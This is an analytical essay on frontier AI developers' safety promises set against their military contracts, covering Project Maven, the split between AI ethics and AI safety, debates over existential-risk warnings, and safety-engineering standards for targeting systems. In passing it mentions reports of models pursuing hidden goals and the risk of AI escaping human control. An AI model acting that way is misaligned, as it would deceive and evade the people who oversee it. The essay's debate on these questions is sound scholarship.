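# AI Developers' Safety Claims, Their Defence and Commercial Contracts, and the Charge That They Neglect Present Harms

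## The companies' safety promises and the objection to them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are among the handful of AI developers that train the most capable general-purpose systems. These developers warn, some more loudly than others, that AI could cause a catastrophe, and most promise to build it safely. They also sell to armed forces. In July 2025 all four agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), under agreements worth up to $200 million each. According to the records behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the purpose was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

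Critics find this hard to reconcile with the promises. Some also argue that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause or contribute to, such as wrongful targeting, surveillance, discrimination and harm to users. The developers see no contradiction. When Anthropic announced its agreement, it wrote that democracies should keep their technological lead "to protect against authoritarian misuse".

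### What the developers say they are for

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In its Charter, it gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It commits to "doing the research required to make AGI safe". It also makes the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first.

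The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings has changed more than the Charter's language would suggest. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the missions that OpenAI reported to the US tax authority each year. In 2016 it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2022 it added the word "safely" to its description of how AI should benefit humanity. In 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence that did not mention safety. OpenAI still publishes the Charter, so the shorter statement does not mean it has renounced its safety commitments, but the tax authority can use the statement in the filing to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission.

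Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes safety more central to its description of itself than the other developers do. *Making AI systems you can rely on* introduces it as "an AI safety and research company". In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that the results could be catastrophic. It justified building them on the grounds that some dangers appear only in the largest models, so researchers need such models to study them. It conceded that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called the matter a balancing act.

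The other two fit the description "founded to make AI safe" less well. Google was a search and advertising business long before it developed AI. Its research arm, Google DeepMind, says it works to build AI "safely and responsibly". Elon Musk started xAI in July 2023. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that its aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk's case for its safety, which he made to two congressmen, according to TIME, was that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity".

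None of these mission statements rules out military work. Developers that have ruled it out did so in other documents, and the dispute is about what those documents cover.

### The terms of the dispute

The product is a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The model that helps a student with an essay can, after some further training, summarise intelligence reports. Anthropic's agreement provides for this kind of adaptation, in the form of prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". A company with a consumer chatbot can therefore become a defence supplier without building a new product from scratch.

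Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its makers intend. Anthropic explains the difficulty by comparing people who supervise a system more competent than themselves to chess novices, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots theirs. AI safety is the field that studies misalignment, as well as dangerous misuse and loss of control of capable AI. Its most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

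In the older discipline of safety engineering, an engineer responsible for a reactor or an aircraft starts from a particular use, works out how the system could fail in that use, and has to show that the expected harm stays below an agreed limit. AI safety has no such agreed limit. Developers instead publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic sketched the idea in 2023, when it said it planned to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met. Each developer writes its own framework and mostly decides for itself whether it has complied.

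Two further controls, usage policies and refusals, apply to everyday requests. A usage policy is a developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its models, and it binds them by contract. If a customer asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent in a garage, the policy forbids the request and the developer can close the customer's account. The developer has also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. But a model may answer a question that the policy forbids, or refuse something that a contract allows. The second problem matters to a military customer. The Intercept obtained two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep refusals to a minimum, though both parties said that these were drafts and that the final contract had no such term.

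Much of the military argument concerns decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. These systems are not autonomous weapons, because a person still decides, but it is unclear how much that approval means when the software makes proposals faster than anyone can check them. The best-known American programme of this kind was also the first that a developer's own staff opposed.

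### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to help analysts interpret the vast number of images its 1,100 drones were collecting, and so better target air strikes on the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September and tried to conceal it by working through a Virginia firm, ECS Federal. Gizmodo and The Intercept exposed the arrangement in March 2018. Google's executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

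More than 4,000 Google employees objected to the project in a letter. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) quotes it: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The employees wanted Google to cancel the project, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Nearly a dozen employees resigned according to The Intercept, or dozens according to Fortune (2018). On 1 June Google told staff it would let the contract lapse. Within a week its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

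The pledge in those principles was narrower than the staff's demand. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The principles still allowed it to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A lawyer could argue that the pledge did not cover Maven, the project that had provoked it, because software that labels a vehicle in drone footage is meant to identify it, and an injury follows only if someone acts on the label. Google called the principles "concrete standards", but wrote in its published copy, *AI Principles*, that the list of excluded uses "may evolve", and in 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons.

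The revolt changed Google's rules for about seven years, but Maven went on without the company. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and later Anthropic worked on it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, and it is now a permanent Pentagon programme.

### How AI ethics and AI safety came apart

Google's employees objected to Maven without relying on a theory about future machines, but researchers were meanwhile dividing over how much weight such theories deserve. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both AI ethics and AI safety to older work, including safety engineering, and dates their formation as fields to the mid-2010s. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the intellectual difference between the two fields. AI safety grew from philosophical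 writing on existential risk and tends to attribute failure to a badly specified objective, while AI ethics grew from the study of technology in society and tends to attribute failure to institutions whose existing inequities a system encodes and spreads. If a hiring program marks down women, a safety researcher instinctively asks how the objective went wrong. An ethics researcher also asks who chose the data and whether the employer should use such a program at all.

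In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known statement of the ethics side, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had grown too big. They pointed to the energy that training consumes and to internet text that overrepresents dominant and often bigoted views. They also argued that the models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, and that readers are misled because they supply the missing meaning themselves. These were all harms of existing systems, and Bender and colleagues thought the people least likely to benefit would bear most of them.

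Timnit Gebru, one of the two first authors, had led research on ethical AI at Google. She left at the beginning of December 2020 amid complaints of censorship. Even *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a polemic against the paper, uses the phrase "resignation/termination" and leaves open whether she resigned or was fired. Her exit strengthened a grievance among ethics researchers that companies had punished people for raising present harms, and that some of the same companies now invested in, or at least voiced support for, the safety camp's concerns. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) records this grievance.

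The dispute reached the public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed. Ethics researchers replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked harm the industry was already doing. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so critics now directed the same objection at the companies selling the technology. Bristow and colleagues collect complaints from that period that such warnings "hijack" the conversation, distract regulators and funders,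 and help companies recruit. Safety researchers answered that their opponents had no sound argument for dismissing the risk of uncontrollable AI, and that fixing only today's harms might amount to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

It would be a mistake to read this as a quarrel between friends and enemies of the industry. Bristow and colleagues, who regard the two camps as stereotypes, find that both generally believe technology companies do not take responsibility seriously. Open combat is also rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 3,555 papers and used a language model to grade how far each engaged with the other field. By that measure 95.4% did not engage at all, and only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side. (Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as a university.)

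The two sides mostly work apart. In a study of 6,442 conference papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. This figure overstates the separation, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields.

### Distraction, dilution and hypocrisy

Critics often make several charges against the developers at once, though each needs its own evidence. An article in The Intercept reported three. The agreements of July 2025 provide for the companies to brief the Pentagon on the future risks of AI, and The Intercept asked Heidy Khlaaf about this. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the industry, and according to the institute she worked at OpenAI as a systems safety engineer from late 2020 to mid-2021. She said that the companies' forecasts so far had been light on evidence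 and leaned towards "speculative 'existential' risks" that suit the companies. She also objected to letting them judge risks on which lives depend. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, said in the same article that the contracts showed the companies' statements of values to be illusory.

Warnings of extinction distract from present harms if they lead legislators, funders and reporters to neglect wrongful arrests or faulty targeting, even if the person giving the warning is entirely sincere. Testing this charge would require tracking funding, news coverage and legislation, because a developer's private motives would reveal very little about the effect.

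The charge of dilution is that developers have replaced the demanding tests of safety engineering with weaker ones of their own, so that a model can enter a targeting system on evidence that no regulator would accept for a nuclear reactor. This charge compares one test with another, so public attention has no bearing on it. A company that published a low standard, always met it and never lied would be diluting standards without being hypocritical.

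The charge of hypocrisy, that a company's conduct does not match its words, is the easiest to make but in some ways the hardest to make precisely, because it depends on what the company had promised at the time. A broken promise also does not show that anyone was distracted from present harms. In the Maven affair, for example, Google's staff accused the company of betraying its values, and the dispute drew a great deal of attention to the military use of AI.

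The charge also applies to the four developers to different degrees. OpenAI's terms barred "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google's pledge lasted until 2025. Both companies withdrew their bans before they signed with the Pentagon, so the agreements broke no published ban, but critics can fairly fault them for abandoning a rule that each had presented as a matter of principle. Anthropic's mission statements never promised to stay out of defence, and xAI had made few promises that its agreement could contradict.

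In a more specific example, Goodfriend observes that Anthropic and OpenAI have maintained "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". But the contracts list that phrase beside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and it can also mean supply drones or programs that patch software. The wording is a reason to ask what the companies built, but it does not prove that they crossed their own red lines.

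## The argument that warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in AI training, citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* among its supporting research. Three days later four of that paper's authors, including Gebru and Bender, rejected the campaign in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products that enriched a few, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a small number of hands. This was an early version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms.

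Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. Their deeper objection was that a letter about "powerful digital minds" treats the machine as the one that acts, when in their view accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". If a chatbot defames someone, they would ask which company released it and after what testing. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four and a former head of ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

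*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Bender and Alex Hanna in Scientific American, extended the argument to AI companies. Hanna is research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Their list of existing harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay staff. In the summer of 2023 executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Bender and Hanna call toothless. They wrote that corporate laboratories justify such posturing with pseudoscientific reports that draw regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". Their examples of junk science include a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4. They also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls and denied that the models could reason.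 That denial has become much harder to maintain, but the distraction argument doesn't depend on it, because a system that can reason can still lead police to arrest the wrong person.

Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell), a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a milder version of the case and, unlike some other critics, does not accuse anyone of bad faith. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she called the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that putting all the focus on it takes attention from what matters now. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of magical thinking about AI*, she thinks training data can explain stories of models teaching themselves new languages or pursuing hidden goals.

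### Why a company might welcome the warnings

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", a passage the philosopher Huw Price quotes in his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors also thought that such talk fuelled a race between nations and let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion.

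Some critics argue that warnings of catastrophe attract investment. A product that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and a customer or investor may notice its power more than its danger. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same point for a business readership. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quote Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of one coin because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

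Gebru's own account in October 2026 was mostly about regulation. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her as saying that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent, and lobby for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. For this to work, the danger has to be unfamiliar. Any court can judge a discriminatory hiring program, but if the hazard is a machine cleverer than its makers, legislators will probably turn to the makers for advice. A debate about rules for future systems can also delay enforcement of laws that already apply to present ones.

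A narrow definition of AI safety can draw some attention away from present harms, even without lobbying. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the field's boundaries, considers what would follow if the term meant only preventing future catastrophe. Research on present harms would become a lower priority unless someone could show that it also reduced catastrophic risk. Legislators seeking advice on AI safety would no longer consult experts on discrimination, and developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

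Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* applies the argument to war. Its author, an AI researcher, observes that stories of a rogue superintelligence cast the developers as "noble guardians" of a great power. Companies discuss misuse by "bad actors", but they picture a lone person making a bioweapon with a chatbot, never the US Department of Defense, which the author believes spends the most on AI weapons. The article also claims that language models currently have little military value, which is hard to reconcile with the agreements of July 2025. If that claim is wrong, the companies' omission of the Department matters more.

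These motives are hard to reconcile. A company that wants to escape regulation takes a risk when it tells legislators that its product may kill everyone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research, a result no AI company would want from its marketing. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, writes from the political left and thinks that the hype is real but that the danger is too and should be taken seriously. Many on the left dismiss such alarm as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it.

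*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the extinction statement of May 2023, offered a sharper test of sincerity. It pointed out that any industry leader who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out should shut down the data centres and hand everything to national governments. None of the signatories from the big developers did so. This is good evidence that they did not expect extinction from the next model, so it is fair to ask why extinction should come ahead of more urgent problems. It is weaker evidence that they were lying, because a person can sincerely fear a danger ten years away.

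### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general AI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer an explanation that does not need cynical executives. They argue that many people in the industry believe what they say, and that the belief itself is the problem. Their name for it is TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out:

- transhumanism, the ambition to enhance human beings through technology
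- extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving machines will abruptly transform the world
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources
- longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority

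On the page that introduces their paper, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say its discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Torres adds that effective altruists, many of whom fear AGI, and "effective accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres would rather developers built well-scoped systems. Engineers can test such a system, for example a program that reads X-rays, against its task, which they cannot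 do completely for a machine meant to do everything.

In this argument, longtermism is the main reason that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. Gebru and colleagues described the Future of Life Institute as longtermist and generally aligned with a future in which humanity colonises space and creates "trillions of digital people". Someone who counts those trillions can conclude that a slight reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any injury to people alive now. By that reasoning, a wrongful arrest looks trivial and can be neglected without anyone being dishonest.

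This history of ideas explains much about why founders talk as they do, but it is weaker as an argument against the warnings, because a belief's origins do not show that it is false. Bundling seven movements together also makes the people who warn of catastrophe look more uniform than they are. Price's example of a worried expert is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and former BBC Reith Lecturer, whose concern about control does not depend on cosmism or on trillions of digital people.

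### Testing the four claimed effects

Most of these complaints first appeared in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt them as a formal argument with two premises, without attributing the whole of it to any one critic. According to the first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they advocate self-regulation.
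3. AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim legislation at possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today. The conclusion that it does distract follows from the premises, so anyone defending the warnings has to reject one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

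Risto Uuk, the second of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper lists this affiliation on its first page. The affiliation does not make the reasoning wrong, but it is relevant because much of the argument depends on how much proof the critics should have to provide.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than the warnings do, since it attracted investors, and the resulting rush made more people worry about extinction. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a cause because money and warnings increased together, but it shows only that causation is unproven. ChatGPT could have started the boom and stories of limitless power could have enlarged it, and the paper contains no measurement that would separate the two effects. They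 also suggest that more investment could support work on present problems, but this is only a possibility, since an investor in a chatbot company is mostly paying for a more capable chatbot.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the charge that executives dominate the debate by noting that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. But signatures are a poor measure of influence, and it was executives who made the commitments to Biden. The paper is more persuasive in arguing that warnings of catastrophe do not cause this dominance. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions while playing down risks, which suggests that executives gain access through money and power, whatever they say about risk. The comparison does not explain why AI executives emphasise their product's dangers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that a push for self-regulation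 could distract from current harms, but they attribute that push to ordinary commercial behaviour.

The rebuttal is weakest on how companies frame public debate. As evidence that companies worry about immediate harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate output from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. The first example shows a company protecting its brand after a public embarrassment. The second concerns what employees could say in private, and a company could silence its staff about every kind of harm while its chief executive spoke in public about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues do have one strong argument, that frightening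 the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. The Sanders and Casar bill, announced after their paper, supports it.

Critics of this argument find their strongest evidence in legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* adds that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. This evidence not only leaves causation unproven but also counts against the claim that attention shifted away from present harms.

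Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read the same period differently. They point out that SB 1047, the vetoed bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from models "not yet known to exist", and that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament. Even a failed bill can take up months of a legislature's time. But SB 1047 would also have required safety testing and made large companies legally liable, and Gebru wants liability, among other things.

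The second premise fails if attention is not a fixed quantity. Swoboda and colleagues rely here on a single 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches and funding for ethics organisations. This counts against the claim that the warnings drove present harms out of view. But the analysis can't show how much faster interest in present harms might have grown without the warnings, in a year when interest in everything to do with AI was rising. Survey experiments and counts of research papers have since tested the effect of the warnings more directly. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about toxic output may put money into cleaning its training data, while one worried about extinction may consider that money wasted.

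The reconstruction also makes the critics' task harder than necessary, because its first premise requires all four effects when one would be enough to cause some distraction. The premise also omits the complaint that Gebru and colleagues pressed hardest, that talk of digital minds shifts blame from companies to machines. If a reporter writes that "the AI" denied someone a benefit, readers may never learn who sold the system, even if investment, executives and legislation stay the same.

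### How small a probability deserves attention

Price's reply to *Nature* sets aside the question of who gains. He first made it in July 2023 with Matthew Connelly, then director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Price had been academic director. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also accused the editors of a mistake in risk management. Their rule was that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price later shortened this to "big bang, low bar".

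Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. Price wants a stricter standard for a threat to the whole species and borrows one from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction.

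The usual way to compare such risks is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. With eight billion people alive, Price's limit gives

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected deaths.

Measured by expected deaths, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction is as bad as an accident certain to kill 800 people, and nobody would tell a government to stop talking about such an accident. The expected loss rises to 80,000 lives at the one-in-100,000 risk NASA's managers aimed for, and to 80 million at the engineers' estimate of one in 100.

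Price concludes that the editors needed overwhelming confidence to dismiss the risk as fearmongering, and that they could not have had the expertise to justify it. Everything could be lost if they were wrong, so he puts the burden of proof on the people who want to set the risk aside. This is a convincing objection to the demand that everyone stop talking about extinction, but it is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. Suppose a policy would cut Price's one-in-ten-million risk by a tenth. It would save 80 lives in expectation, fewer than a rule on military targeting that was sure to save 100. Someone dividing the money needs to know what each policy would achieve, not just how large the catastrophe would be.

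Critics reply that an expected loss is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it, and that people have more or less invented this probability. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold but often unsubstantiated claims and "speculative calculations" of catastrophic tipping points. They argue that multiplying loss by probability works poorly for a future that nobody can verify or falsify. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that the unknowns in distant forecasts multiply so quickly that planning around them becomes impractical. Forecasters can also raise the expected loss by assuming a larger catastrophe. If they count a trillion future people instead of the eight billion alive today, the same one-in-ten-million chance gives an expected loss of 100,000 lives, although nobody has learned anything new about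 AI.

Price anticipated the objection. He writes that Thiokol's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers often must rely on experts' imprecise estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. He also discusses "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can win an argument by inventing a big enough threat. Price accepts this point but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, where the "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

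The critics dispute those claimed probabilities. Price's source for them is a survey published in 2021 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, one of the seven movements in Gebru and Torres's bundle. Thiokol's engineers had designed the system they were worried about and had identified the part that would fail, a difference Price acknowledges. His rule is still an argument against treating the risk as zero. But a critic may accept that the risk is real and ask how much money it should take from work on wrongful arrests or faulty targeting. Answering that requires an estimate that both sides would trust, and the survey does not provide one.

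## The argument that AI safety methods weaken the standards for military systems

Price took his limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that in a democracy the public and its representatives should set such a limit for AI that helps to choose military targets. They accuse AI developers and AI safety organisations of taking over that role, through a process they call safety revisionism. This is the charge of dilution, with the added claim that the weaker tests often have names taken from safety engineering.

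For example, an officer who worries about civilian deaths may ask for proof that a targeting system is safe, receive a document called a safety case, and approve the system without noticing that the document doesn't cover targeting.

### How engineers decide that a system is safe enough

Safety engineers start with hazards, the conditions in which a system could cause harm. For software that proposes targets, one hazard is labelling an ambulance as a military vehicle. Engineers look for everything that could cause this, such as a blurred image or an out-of-date map, and work out what would happen if nobody noticed.

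They then need to know how much risk is too much. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or a person will put up with, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an international standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By that definition, nobody can call a system safe before deciding how much risk is tolerable.

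Testing consists of verification, which checks that the system meets its safety specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job without unacceptable risk where people will use it. A targeting program might pass verification because it never proposes a building on a list of protected sites, but fail validation because the list is out of date and omits a school where families are now sheltering.

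The Pentagon's own standard for this work, MIL-STD-882, directs engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from those that remain, and it defines thresholds for acceptable risk. A team that followed it would ask whether the software needs to propose targets in a crowded city before asking how to train the people who check the proposals.

Engineers can express a threshold as a safety integrity level (SIL), which specifies how reliably a safeguard must work when something goes wrong:

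| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

### Starr and the nuclear precedent

Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, tried to commercialise nuclear power and helped pioneer probabilistic risk analysis. He is a good choice of authority because he did not oppose the military. He thought President Truman was right to use atomic weapons against Japan, and he developed his methods during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

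In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed two figures for the risk from a nuclear plant. The upper bound was 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, which is about the risk people accept in everyday life. The design target was 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. He left a wide gap because any estimate of a plant's risk is uncertain.

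Starr's abstract converts the target into 0.1 deaths a year per million people, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat the conversion. It is wrong by a factor of ten:

10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01 deaths a year per million people.

That is one death a year among 100 million people. The mistake is in the conversion, not the exponent, because *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) also gives Starr's goal as 10⁻⁸ and puts it 10,000 times below his upper limit. The mistake does not affect the argument.

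Starr also thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risk but not decide how much of it to accept, and he saw experts making that decision as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West apply this argument to AI developers that set their own thresholds. In their view, a company that decides how much failure is acceptable in a targeting system is deciding how many people may die.

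Khlaaf and Myers West add a second argument from Starr, about how societies count harm. On an individual scale, each further day of disability for the same person counts as worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. A societal scale gives more weight to the total. Starr thought democracies mixed the two, while autocracies and military organisations relied too heavily on the societal scale. Khlaaf and Myers West see American AI policy moving towards the autocratic pattern. But if military organisations already count harm this way, AI developers aren't solely to blame for it.

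The history of nuclear regulation supports Khlaaf and Myers West on who set the limits. The companies that built reactors took part in the discussion, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, made the decision. Its advisory committee called for numerical safety goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. In 1982 it published a draft for comment, which included a guideline that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. It published a revised policy in 1983 and tried it out before adopting a final version in 1986.

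The same history is less helpful on timing, because commercial reactors were already running when the first method for quantifying their safety appeared in 1975. Until then, regulators had relied on engineering judgement that a plant posed "no undue risk" and had never directly said how safe was safe enough. Agreement was also hard to reach. Solomon and Nelson reviewed about 90 proposed criteria and found that they often differed by orders of magnitude, although their justifications were equally plausible. Some implied that existing reactors were unsafe.

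Starr was more relaxed about the process than Khlaaf and Myers West's account suggests. He wrote in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had historically found acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction. By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, and his proposal relied heavily on the industry's financial interest in safety, with the NRC checking that companies acted on it. A developer could cite that proposal in defence of self-regulation. The incentive is much weaker in AI, though, because a developer may lose nothing when its model helps to misidentify a target, whereas a company whose reactor melts down loses the reactor.

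### How "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" changed

In AI, "safety" often means alignment or the absence of dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West object that these meanings concern a system's goals and its potential misuse. Engineers must also consider harm that a system causes while doing the job it was given. For example, a perfectly aligned targeting model could still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

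Khlaaf and Myers West think the new meaning of "safety" has also made safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and his examples of what to build included "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

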